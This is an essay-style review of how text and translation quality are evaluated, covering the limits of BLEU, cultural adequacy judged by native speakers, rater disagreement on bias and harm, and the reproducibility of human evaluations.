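Text simplification systems rewrite text in easier language, often by splitting long sentences. Sulem, Abend and Rappoport examined BLEU on this task in 2018. According to Kané and colleagues, they found that BLEU had a very low, and in some cases negative, correlation with human ratings of grammar, meaning and simplicity.

BLEU can score an ungrammatical output above one that is simpler and grammatical. Suppose the reference is "Engineers built the bridge in 1932, and it collapsed in 2007." A system that splits it into "Engineers built the bridge in 1932. It collapsed in 2007." gets a BLEU score of 0.58. A system that keeps one long sentence but writes "it collapse" gets 0.76.

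Grammatical error correction has a similar problem, because the faulty input is already very close to the reference. If the input is "He don't know how to bake." and the reference is "He doesn't know how to bake.", a system that changes nothing gets a BLEU score of 0.64. A system that corrects the mistake by writing "He does not know how to bake." gets only 0.54.

Reference-free scoring avoids this by judging the text on its own. Zhu and Bhat (2020), in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*, use the language model BERT to score grammar in two ways. They hide each word in turn and have the model estimate how probable it is, given the words around it. For a sentence of $k$ words $w_1, \dots, w_k$, they add up the results:

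$$l = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(w_j \mid \text{all the other words})$$

GRUEN scores the grammar of each sentence partly by totaling how probable its words are in context. "Don't" should be less probable than "doesn't" after "He", so a sentence with that error should get a lower total. GRUEN also uses BERT to classify each sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical, after training it on 10,657 labeled English sentences from linguistics publications. It adds the two scores, averages them over the text, and combines the result with measures of repetition, focus and coherence.

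Zhu and Bhat tested GRUEN, which scores text without references, on 2,086 news summaries that people had rated for grammar. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.11 for both BLEU and ROUGE, even using the best-performing version of each. References were therefore of little help in judging grammar here, though 0.43 is only a moderate correlation. A reference-free score also can't show whether a text is true to its source, so GRUEN could give "The plan was approved" full marks for grammar even if it contradicts the source. GRUEN's classifier also needs thousands of labelled sentences, which many languages don't have.

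### Inserted errors and real ones

Errors that researchers insert may not resemble the ones that systems make. A current translation system is very unlikely to write "Her announced", and its real mistakes rarely occur in otherwise perfect sentences. Amrhein and colleagues point out that adding an error to a copy of the reference tests metrics only on translations with a single error, so in many of their examples the better translation also has faults. The reviewers for *XQ-MEval* thought that its combinations of errors could look unnatural, though they were still valid errors. *XQ-MEval* also examined real translations into German and Russian, and again found that three trained metrics gave different scores to translations of similar quality in the two languages. It didn't repeat this check for BLEU or chrF.

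A metric that ranks every pair correctly in a controlled test may still fail on real translations, where the wording varies. In most controlled tests, the two versions are identical except for the error, which makes them unusually easy to compare. Translations from two real systems also differ in many harmless ways, and those differences can change a BLEU score more than a wrong word ending does. A metric that can't rank the easy pairs is unlikely to do better on real ones.

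The detection rates also don't measure how many real errors a metric would catch. DEMETR has about 1,000 examples of most kinds of error, so BLEU's 78.7% weights swapped words and wrong numbers about equally, regardless of how often systems make each mistake.

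## Studies of cultural adequacy with native-speaker raters

Cultural adequacy is whether a text conveys culture-specific meaning correctly and suits its readers' norms. Xia and colleagues measured it with one questionnaire item for Cantonese, Japanese and Turkish, but the same score can reflect very different faults. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues had native Arabic speakers rate chatbot replies about religion, family and other sensitive topics from 1 (strongly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate) and explain each score. Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84, and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, averaged 3.83. When raters gave Gemini a 1 or 2, they objected to a secular or Western framing in 28% of their explanations and to errors of fact or scripture in 6%. For Fanar, the figures were 6% and 29%.

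Raters can judge at least four parts of cultural adequacy separately: idioms and proverbs, culture-specific things and institutions, forms of address and politeness, and the setting of a story. In each part, a text can match the reference closely and fail, or differ from it and succeed. The numbers in brackets are BLEU scores:

| Part | Reference | Close but wrong | Different but acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
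| Idioms | Asking too many questions will only bring yourself problems | Asking too many questions will only bring them problems (0.75) | If you ask too much, you will only make trouble for yourself (0.08) |
| Things and institutions | The women painted alpana on the courtyard floor | The women painted rangoli on the courtyard floor (0.50) | Women drew alpana designs across the courtyard (0.14) |
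| Address and politeness | Please let me pay for the ride | Please let me thank you for the ride (0.35) | No, I insist, how much do I owe? (0.00) |
| Setting | The rickshaw driver stopped at the petrol pump near the bazaar | The rickshaw driver stopped at the gas station near the bazaar (0.59) | The driver pulled in at a pump to fill up his rickshaw (0.05) |

Most of these sentences are invented, but the faults come from the studies below. The Chinese idiom in the first row means making trouble for oneself, so "them" is the wrong pronoun. Alpana is a decorative art of Bengal, and a reader objected when a story about a wedding in Kolkata used the pan-Indian word "rangoli" instead. The third row is a reply to an Iranian taxi driver who has said "Be my guest this time", a ritual offer that the passenger should refuse. The last row is set in Pakistan, where people say "petrol pump".

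### CulT-Eval

CulT-Eval is a set of 7,959 Chinese sentences with English translations, which Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Worlds*, posted in March 2026. They had GPT-5 search literature, folklore, film subtitles, news and official publications for sentences with culture-bound expressions. Trained annotators then checked the results and sorted the expressions into five categories:

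| Category | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 2,512 | "Three cobblers", from a proverb in which they match a master strategist |
| Social | 2,399 | "Red tourism", visits to sites of Communist history |
| Material | 1,594 | *Majiazi*, a log shelter |
| Ecological | 833 | "Grain Rain", a period in the traditional calendar |
| Religious | 621 | Confucianism |

The annotators marked the expression in both languages and added a one-sentence explanation of its meaning. People then judged whether machine translations conveyed the marked expression correctly. These are the correlations between that judgement and six metrics:

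| Metric | Pearson | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| chrF++ | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| MetricX-QE (trained, uses no reference) | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| COMET | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| ACRE (the researchers' own) | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The first five metrics were at a disadvantage because they scored the whole sentence, while people judged only the marked expression. The expression averages about four of the sentence's 23 Chinese characters, so even a metric that scored whole sentences perfectly would not match these ratings perfectly. Han and colleagues also found that BLEU and chrF scores fell when a translation left the expression out, but hardly changed when it translated the expression word for word, replaced it with something generic, or added explanations that the source doesn't contain.

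ACRE uses a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to compare the translation with the annotators' explanation:

$$\text{ACRE} = v \cdot (\alpha F + \beta C)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the translation has the right meaning and 0 if it doesn't, so a fluent translation with the wrong meaning gets zero. The score $F$ measures fidelity to the source, and $C$ measures clarity to an English reader who knows nothing about Chinese culture. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the category.

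ACRE leads partly because it was the only metric given the explanations. In a test on translations by one system, its correlation with human judgement was 0.88. This fell to 0.62 without the explanations, but only to 0.85 without the reference translations. An explanation of what an expression means seems to help a judge much more than one accepted translation does.

Han and colleagues illustrate the failure of BLEU and COMET with two translations, of which they print only fragments:

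| Chinese expression | Reference | Translation | BLEU | COMET | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 吃软不吃硬 | amenable to coaxing but not coercion | better to persuasion than force | 32.1 | 0.83 | wrong |
| 关系户 | typical issue of nepotism | typical case of nepotism | 20.3 | 0.64 | right |

The first expression literally means "eats soft, not hard" and describes someone who responds to gentleness but not to pressure. The second refers to people who get favours through connections. In the printed fragments, the wrong translation shares only the word "to" with its reference, while the right one shares "typical", "of" and "nepotism". The wrong translation must therefore get its higher BLEU score from the rest of the sentence, which shows how little the marked expression can affect the score.

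But the human verdict on the first translation is debatable, because "Better to persuasion than force" is close to what the idiom means. The judges may have objected that the translation presents force as merely less effective, while the idiom rules it out, but the paper gives no reason. It also doesn't report how many people judged the translations or how well they agreed. The tables of system results are blank in the posted version, so readers can't check the claim that the stronger language models did better than dedicated translation systems.

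A smaller study with better-documented raters found similar correlations. Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, collected 900 translations of idioms in context from nine systems. They tested 20 native Chinese speakers fluent in English on a trial task, kept the best five, and had three of them rate each translation. The correlation with these ratings was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.39 for COMET. Scoring only the words that translated the idiom raised the correlations to 0.34 and 0.47, which still left most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

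A literal translation can fail even when every word is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) includes an idiom that literally means "cumin in a camel's mouth" and has the reference translation "a drop in the ocean". The literal version scored 1 out of 5 for meaning.

### Stories in Urdu

An open-ended story usually has no reference text, so readers have to judge its details for themselves. Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, gave the same 31 titles to GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 and asked each model for a 2,000-word Urdu story "in a Pakistani cultural context". One native speaker marked the faults in all 93 stories. Four others independently marked 15 stories each. These are the main counts from the study, which appeared in September 2026:

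| Fault | GPT | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 72 | 138 | 106 |
| Gender or case agreement | 41 | 92 | 39 |
| Spelling | 16 | 40 | 52 |
| Missing space between words | 79 | 11 | 50 |
| Long dashes | 261 | 320 | 42 |
| Letters from other scripts | 11 | 14 | 61 |
| Contradictions and wrong facts, including kinship terms | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| Western-influenced cultural mismatch | 3 | 0 | 5 |

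The paper gives the same three numbers for agreement errors and for grammatical but meaningless sentences, so one of those rows is probably a copying mistake.

Many of the grammatical errors involve features that English lacks. In Urdu, the subject of a completed action with an object takes the marker *ne*, which Qwen left out of "Zarin quietly put the gun down". GPT treated the feminine word for a dog's bark as masculine throughout a sentence. Spelling errors included a wrong form of the word for "matchbox" and an extra mark in the word for "calamity".

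The total number of faults depends heavily on which faults the researchers counted. DeepSeek had the fewest overall, with 415 against GPT's 532. But more than a third of all the faults were long dashes, which Urdu prose doesn't normally use. Without them, GPT had 271 faults and DeepSeek had 373.

The annotators measured Pakistani cultural fidelity by marking references that didn't fit Pakistan, and they recorded wrong kinship terms as contradictions. Urdu has separate words for a father's mother (*dadi*) and a mother's mother (*nani*), and DeepSeek used *dadi* for a mother's mother. It also had a wife address her husband as "son". Some of its characters switched into Punjabi, although the prompt specified Urdu. GPT had a rickshaw driver mention a "gas station". It also put yellow wallpaper in a village house in Punjab, where people normally paint or whitewash their walls, but one of the 31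 titles was "The Yellow Wallpaper", so the prompt may have caused that.

Eight cultural mismatches in 93 stories are too few to support Adeeba and colleagues' description of "pervasive cultural shallowness", even with the 50 contradictions added, since many of those weren't cultural. The examples do show that fluent Urdu can contain mistakes a Pakistani writer would be unlikely to make. The agreement between annotators, a kappa of 0.81, adds little support for the broader claim because it includes labels for the names of characters and cities, which are easy to agree on. There were too few cultural mismatches to calculate agreement on them separately.

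The researchers then had GPT-5.5 correct 15 of the stories. It found about 90% of the language errors that people had marked, but left in a Muslim character's cremation and a full moon on Eid, a festival that begins at the new moon. They conclude that proofreading can't fix cultural faults. However, they had told the model to correct only grammar, spelling, spacing and meaningless sentences, so the test doesn't show whether it would have found the cremation if asked about culture.

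### Errors and cultural detail

Stories with little cultural content do well on a count of cultural errors because they have less to get wrong. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) measured both the errors and the amount of cultural content. They recruited 108 native speakers from 71 places in India and gave each of them five stories set in their own city, town or village, written in English or an Indian language by a selection of six models. The readers marked 2,925 faults in the 540 stories, and 88% of the stories had at least one. The 88% figure also counts spelling and logic faults, and only one person read each story.

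Llama 3.3 had the fewest faults, with 3.5 per story against 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Llama's stories mentioned an average of 46 culture-specific items, such as foods, clothes and customs, while Gemini's mentioned 87. Readers rated Gemini's stories as easier to relate to, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.3 for Llama's, so choosing a model by fault count alone would have favored the one with less relatable stories.

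Some details are accurate but wrong for the story. One reader objected that describing the smell of filter coffee in a South Indian home was a stereotype, because many people there prefer tea. An overlap metric would score the story higher for mentioning filter coffee if a reference story also mentioned it.

Closeness to an existing text is an even less useful measure when the task is to adapt that text for another culture, because a system that changes nothing matches the original perfectly and fails the task. In *DIWALI* (2025), five people rated how relevant texts adapted by language models were to Indian culture. The best model averaged only 2.68 on a six-point scale.

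### Politeness in Persian

A text can be fluent or polite by general standards and still be wrong for its readers. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) studied *taarof*, the Iranian custom of refusing an offer at first, insisting on paying and playing down compliments. They wrote 450 scenes, only some of which called for taarof, and five native speakers reviewed them. In one scene, a boss getting up for coffee offers some to an employee, who should decline before accepting.

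An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite. But when a scene called for taarof, only 41.7% of the replies followed the custom. The most common failures were accepting an offer at once, simply thanking someone for a compliment, and making a direct request.

The researchers also asked people to write replies to 30 scenes. In scenes that called for taarof, native speakers followed the custom 81.8% of the time, people of Iranian heritage 60.0%, and non-Iranians 42.3%. They used GPT-4 to compare each reply with a written description of the expected behaviour, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 50. These results suggest that raters from outside the culture would miss many violations, although people who don't follow a custom may still recognize it.

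### Whose culture counts

Nearly a fifth of the native speakers' own replies broke the custom as the researchers had defined it from academic and cultural references. Some speakers may have misread the scene, but others may not follow the custom as the references describe it. Native speakers can also disagree because they come from different regions, generations or social classes, and when they do, asking one of them doesn't settle which answer is right.

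To measure regional differences in India, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, put 611 questions about everyday life to five people from each of five regions. They accepted an answer for a region if at least four of its five people gave it. Every region had an accepted answer to 132 of the questions, but the answer was the same in all five regions for only 52 of those (39%). For example, the usual gift for new parents was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west.

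The true differences may be smaller than this, because the researchers counted overlapping answers as different, such as "silk" and "silk and cotton", or "bangles" and "jewellery". The sample of 25 people, recruited through an online platform, is also too small to represent a country of India's size. But some differences are clearly real. Asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the south named the bull-taming sport *jallikattu* and people in central India named kite flying. Two readers could therefore give a story about kite flying a 5 and a 2, and both be right about their own regions.

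Age and class are harder to study because researchers often recruit whoever is nearby. Bhagat and colleagues developed their list of cultural faults with 24 people from one academic institution, averaging about 24 years old. The 108 readers who then applied the list were more varied, and 38 of them came from places with fewer than 100,000 people. But the categories they used reflected what young, educated people had noticed. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that religion, caste, gender and city or country life could matter within a single region, but they didn't measure any of these.

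The choice of question can also favour one group. Altinisik and colleagues asked whether replies fit norms "widely recognized" in Arab societies, and raters marked down replies that presented settled matters as open questions. An Arab reader who considers one of those matters unsettled might prefer such a reply. Three people, usually from different countries, rated each reply, and two raters' scores were within a point of each other about three-quarters of the time. But on the most disputed replies, some raters gave a 1 and others a 5, with coherent reasons on both sides.

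Averaging hides disagreement among raters. A reply that all three raters find mediocre (3, 3, 3) gets the same average as one that offends one rater and suits another (1, 3, 5). *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority voting also fails because it discards minority raters' judgments.

The alternative is to report the disagreement, an approach known as perspectivism. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which may give raters different weights but still produces one label, from a strong version, which keeps the full distribution of ratings. Researchers can test a metric against such a distribution too. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes contests that use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares:

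$$d = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Suppose half of the readers find a reply appropriate and half don't. A metric that predicts a 60/40 split has a total error of 0.2 (0.1 for each group), while one that predicts everyone will find the reply appropriate has a total error of 1.0.

A developer can see from a distribution of ratings that the choice of reply depends on the audience, though not which reply to send. If southern readers like a story and northern readers don't, the developer can ask where the user lives or choose a less local detail, but couldn't tell from an average rating of 3 that either would help.

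The strongest objection to keeping all disagreement is that some of it is just error. For example, a rater who accepts *dadi* as the word for a mother's mother has missed a mistake. Raters can agree closely on questions with a right answer. In *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026), a study of non-literal translation, the correlations between raters were above 0.9. It makes sense to correct mistakes about what an idiom or kinship term means, but to keep the distribution of ratings for questions such as which gift suits a new baby's parents.

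Discussion can help distinguish raters' mistakes from differences in cultural interpretation. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, had 19 people from five African communities rate illustrated stories about living with diabetes. The raters then met in groups to discuss the stories they had scored differently. They could change their interpretation if they had overlooked a detail, or explain and keep it if they viewed a custom differently.

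Researchers need several raters from each group before they can attribute a disagreement to region, age or class. If one Egyptian rates a reply 5 and one Syrian rates it 1, the cause could be their countries, ages, religious views or personal taste.

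## Studies of people rating bias and harm

Bias and harm cover several different faults, and raters need different information to spot each one:

| Fault | Example | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | "All Asians love kung fu movies" | A sense of how such claims affect the group |
| Slur | An insulting name for a group | Who is speaking, since members may use the word among themselves |
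| Unequal treatment | Two job references based on the same facts call Mark "brilliant" and Maria "pleasant" | Both texts |
| Wrong gender | A translation turns a female lawyer into a male one | The source, or the person's gender |

Each job reference would look fine by itself, so a rater who sees only one can't detect the unequal treatment.

The wording of the question also affects ratings. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, told raters that a toxic comment is one "likely to make people leave a discussion", and had them rate insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity separately. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked raters for their own opinions of how offensive and how racist a post was. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about.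 A man who isn't bothered by a joke about women might call it inoffensive when asked for his own opinion, but toxic when asked whether it would be toxic to women.

### One wrong word

Suppose a system translates "She worked as a lawyer in Lima for ten years before moving to Quito" into Spanish. The reference is *Trabajó durante diez años como abogada en Lima antes de mudarse a Quito*. Spanish usually leaves out "she", so *abogada* is the only word that shows the lawyer is a woman. Here are two translations that each change one word:

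| Change | Effect for the reader | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *abogada* to *abogado* | The lawyer is now a man | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| *mudarse* to *trasladarse* | None, since both mean "to move" | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

BLEU and ROUGE-1 can give a sentence with the wrong gender the same score as one with a harmless synonym, and chrF can score the wrong gender higher because it counts shared letters. *MuLER* (2023) found that English sentences differing only in gender get a BLEU score of about 0.8.

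A more direct check looks only at the words that carry gender. *Test Suites Task* (2023) describes one for the MuST-SHE test set, whose references list the correct and the wrong form of each such word. Term coverage is the share of these words that the system produces in either form, and gender accuracy is the share of those produced that have the correct gender. If a system produces 8 of 10 listed words and gets the gender of 6 right, its coverage is 80% and its accuracy 75%. A system that avoids choosing a gender by writing *jurista*, which is the same for men and women, lowers its coverage but not its accuracy.

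Trained metrics are better at noticing the wrong gender, but they have their own bias. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested 11 metrics that score translations without a reference. When the English sentence made the gender clear, one metric, xCOMET XL, failed to score the correct translation higher in 10% of cases, and it made 1.8 times as many errors for women as for men. When the English left the gender open, most metrics scored the masculine translation higher than the feminine one, although both were correct.

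### What gender errors cost users

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured how much work it takes to correct gender. They had 88 people edit Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish and German. For each set of 250 sentences, the participants produced one version that referred to women and one that referred to men, and nobody edited the same sentence twice. These are the total editing times for professional translators on four of the sets, in hours and minutes:

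| Sentences | Feminine version | Masculine version |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear from the English | 2:58 | 2:11 |
| Italian, gender left open | 2:38 | 0:57 |
| Spanish, gender left open | 2:13 | 1:13 |
| German, gender left open | 2:12 | 0:30 |

Across all six sets in the study, the feminine versions took about twice as long and needed just over three times as many edits. At typical rates for English to Italian, a customer who pays by the amount of editing would pay €203 for the feminine version and €177 for the masculine one. If the customer pays by the word, the price is the same for both versions and the translator is not paid for the extra work.

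The gap would be smaller in ordinary text, because every sentence in the study mentioned a person whose gender Italian, Spanish or German has to express. The study also used only one translation system. But it shows that BLEU is a poor guide to the difference in editing. Savoldi and colleagues computed BLEU against a feminine and a masculine reference for each sentence, and the difference between the two scores had a correlation of only -0.19 with the difference in editing.

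Human ratings can also miss this harm, although the study didn't test that. If the source is "I was a student", a masculine Spanish translation is correct, so a rater who sees only that sentence could score it 100 out of 100, even though it would be wrong for any woman who uses it. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 relied on people to measure bias. In 18 of those, people judged the output but weren't treated as users it might affect.

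### Does it matter who rates?

Sap and colleagues ran two experiments in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, including five that expressed anti-Black views. The more a participant agreed with a set of racist beliefs, the less racist they found those five posts, with a correlation of -0.57. The correlation with conservative politics was -0.44. Race made less difference. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, and their ratings of how racist the posts were didn't differ significantly. More conservative participants also tended to find posts in African American English more offensive, even when the posts contained no swearing or prejudice.

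In the second experiment, which was closer to ordinary data collection, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. Raters with more racist beliefs again tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, but raters' race, gender and politics had no clear effect.

Goyal and colleagues compared African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group of raters who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments, for a total of 382,500 ratings. The odds that the control group marked a comment as an attack on identity were 0.905 times the odds for LGBTQ raters. If LGBTQ raters marked 10% of comments, the control group would mark about 9.1%. African American raters were also slightly more likely than the control group to see attacks on identity, but slightly less likely to see insults.

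Groups whose scores differ little on average can still differ more on particular comments. The African American and control groups' average toxicity scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12% of comments. Two groups of five raters from the same population would also differ that much on some comments, so identity can't explain all of these differences. But 71% of the disputed comments mentioned one of the identities in the study, compared with about half of the comments on which the two groups' averages were equal.

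Suvarna and colleagues compared how members and non-members of eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people, judged harm in posts about those groups. Three members and three non-members rated each of 6,822 posts, and the two panels disagreed on 27.5% of them. Non-members more often saw harm where members didn't, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people. The reverse was true for posts about Asian people. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.30 to 0.47, so two panels of three would often disagree even if identity had no effect. The consistent direction of the differences is therefore better evidence that identity matters than the 27.5% figure.

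Suvarna and colleagues conclude that group members' ratings should be the gold standard. That makes sense for judging what is toxic to a group, since its members know more about this, but less sense for questions such as whether a comment contains a threat. Group members also disagree with each other.

More recent studies suggest that the text affects ratings far more than the rater's background does. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Features of the requests, such as a danger to children, explained 27% of the variation in scores, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted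 for about six times as much variance as differences between raters, and gender had no significant effect.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four large sets of ratings of offensive or hateful English posts. Their model gave each rater a separate baseline, because some people rate everything harshly. In the two sets they analysed in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself, although an earlier analysis of one set had found such effects. That set has 13,036 ratings but only 262 raters, so an analysis that treats the ratings as independent can mistake a few harsh raters for a difference between groups. The same problem may have made the differences that Goyal and colleagues found look more certain than they were.

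Raters' traits did matter in combination with the text. In one dataset, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. However, when Maurer and colleagues split the raters of another dataset into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Two demographically balanced panels can therefore give different results. They suggest spending money on the texts where raters' backgrounds are most likely to matter, for example by having many women from different backgrounds rate posts with slurs against women.

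### Hausa, Swahili and other languages

All the rater studies above except the one on tweets used English texts alone. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined what is available in Hausa, Swahili and French. They treated each language in a multilingual data set separately, which gave them 25 language-specific sets, and looked for an agreement figure based on that language's own labels. Only six sets had one:

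| Data set | Language | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AfriHate | Hausa | 0.75 |
| AfriSenti | Hausa | 0.66 |
| AfriHate | Swahili | 0.55 |
| Political hate speech | Swahili | 0.44, later 0.55 |
| XTREMESPEECH | Swahili | 0.13 |
| PolyGuard | French | 0.47 |

Both Hausa figures are fairly high, but only the 0.75 measures agreement about abuse. AfriSenti's labels record whether a tweet is positive or negative. Both figures are also free-marginal, meaning they are calculated as if chance would produce each label equally often. This can make agreement look much better when one label is far more common. In the earlier example, where two raters each rejected a different one of ten translations, the free-marginal figure is 0.60 and Cohen's kappa is -0.11.

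The lowest figure comes from a carefully run project that recruited local fact-checkers to distinguish derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. Onuoha and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the categories rather than the raters. This is plausible because the project designed its scale for comparing countries, and the boundaries may not match distinctions that Kenyan readers make. But unclear instructions or careless work could also lower agreement, and a single figure can't distinguish between these causes.

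They found other gaps besides the missing agreement figures. Neither Swahili nor Hausa had any material by native speakers on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had no self-harm data at all, even translated. In one project, translated safety policies scored 93 for quality in Swahili but 66 in Hausa, below the project's threshold of 70. They acknowledge that their audit is weakened by having only one person assess each set, so nobody knows how far a second assessor would have agreed.

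*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement in ten African languages, including Hausa and Swahili. For each of about 500 local scenarios per language, a language model wrote two harmless requests and two harmful ones. Three native speakers labelled each request as safe or unsafe. Where agreement was low, the researchers told the raters so and had them review their labels, without revealing which ones were disputed. After this review, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.985.

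The review is a sensible way to correct careless mistakes. Because raters didn't know which labels were in dispute, they couldn't simply copy the majority. But a rater who hears that agreement is low may start choosing the answer they expect others to give. If so, the ratings are no longer fully independent, and high agreement is weaker evidence that each person saw the same harm.

Agreement was 1.000 for Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. If each rater had made one mistake per 1,000 requests, they would have disagreed on about six in 2,000 requests, lowering the share of unanimous labels to 0.997. Either these raters were exceptionally careful or something else made their labels match. The requests were probably also easy to classify, since the model wrote them to be clearly safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues instead chose borderline requests, such as a question about what academic literature records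 on self-harm, and found wide disagreement.

High agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but not that other speakers of the language would choose the same ones. Publishing agreement scores from before the review and having new raters label a sample would help show how reliable the labels are.

### One label or the full spread

Azime and colleagues settled each request's category of harm by majority vote. This is practical because a filter has to either block a request or let it through, and voting also removes isolated mistakes. But if ten people rate a post about a small community, and only the two who belong to it recognize an insult, the post will be labeled harmless by eight votes to two. Adding more raters in the same proportions won't change the result.

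The strong version of perspectivism recommends keeping all ten ratings. With them, a moderator could have someone review any post that members of the targeted group find hateful. Li and colleagues also favor keeping the spread of ratings, and their evidence partly supports this. Models that took account of the individual rater predicted harm ratings better than models that predicted one answer for everyone.

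But a minority judgment doesn't always deserve more weight. The participants in Sap and colleagues' study who saw little racism in anti-Black posts because of their own beliefs may also be a minority. A spread of ratings preserves their view just as it preserves the view of the people the posts insult. To tell the two views apart, researchers need to know something about the raters and their reasons.

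Researchers should publish the individual ratings and say how they turned them into a label, because readers can't recover the ratings from a majority label. Researchers also have to protect raters' identities when the raters come from small communities. Goyal and colleagues had an outside company recruit the raters and received only pseudonymized data.

Collecting several ratings per text can harm raters, because more of them have to read abuse repeatedly. Goyal and colleagues capped at 30% the share of comments that an automatic filter flagged as likely to be toxic, and gave raters a chatroom for support. Azime and colleagues provided safety training, breaks and extra time. At least one team in the audit, which collected offensive posts in Hausa, avoided having posts rated twice to limit this harm, so it had no figure for agreement between raters. The problem is worst in languages with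 few trained raters, where the same people would have to read most of the abuse.

Having more than one person rate only a sample of the posts is a reasonable compromise. If three people each rate 5,000 abusive posts, they read 15,000 in total. If one person rates every post and two others each check the same random 300, the total is 5,600. With 80% raw agreement between two raters, a sample of 300 gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem with the labels.

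## Repeated ratings: how far human judges agree with one another

Researchers can test the reliability of human ratings by repeating them. They can give the same texts to the same raters again, give them to other raters, or have a second team repeat the whole study. Each test catches a different problem. Someone who scores a translation 80 in the morning and 60 in the afternoon is careless or unsure. If one person consistently gives it 80 and another consistently gives it 60, they have different standards. Two raters can also agree closely and still reach a conclusion that another panel wouldn't, for example if both happen to be strict about grammar.

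### Other raters, and the same rater again

Zouhar and colleagues, whose translators' scores differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100, also mixed duplicates of some translations into the job. The same person's two scores for a text differed by 8 to 14 points on average, depending on how many translations were on the screen. With one translation at a time, the average difference was 9.7 points within a rater and 20.0 between raters. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, inconsistency within each rater accounts for about a quarter of the variance between raters, since (9.7/20.0)² is 0.24. The rest comes from lasting differences between raters, such as how strict each person is. The duplicates were all part of one job, so scores given months apart would probably differ more.

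Raters also mark different words as errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared separate rounds of human error marking on WMT data from 2023 and found an F1 overlap of at most 0.51. Two people who each mark four words and have two in common would get 0.50. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two people can find the same mistake but mark different amounts of text, such as "before to eat" and "to eat".

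### Repeating a whole study

For the ReproHum project, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, looked for human evaluations to repeat among 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. They excluded 61 as unsuitable, for example because the raters had to be doctors or would have cost more than $2,000. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 gave enough public information to repeat the evaluation. The number of raters was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of rater was unclear in 37.

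The team then wrote to all 116 papers' authors, and 39% replied. Many who replied couldn't help, most often because they had been graduate students who had since moved on and hadn't kept the files. After several rounds of questions, the team had full details for 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116. They chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five, some bad enough to make any conclusion unsafe. These results don't show how many of the original findings were wrong, since nobody could check most of them.

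Belz and colleagues gave up on exact copies. They standardized a larger set of experiments, corrected faults where necessary, and planned for two laboratories to repeat each one. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight new repeats of six experiments. The table shows how many pairs of systems came out in the original order:

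| What raters judged | Raters in each repeat | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning | 120 | 6 of 6, in both repeats |
| How informative a summary is | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| How readable a question for children is | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether restyled text keeps the meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Which of two summaries is better overall | 4 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether a scientific definition contains errors | 2 | 1 of 3 |

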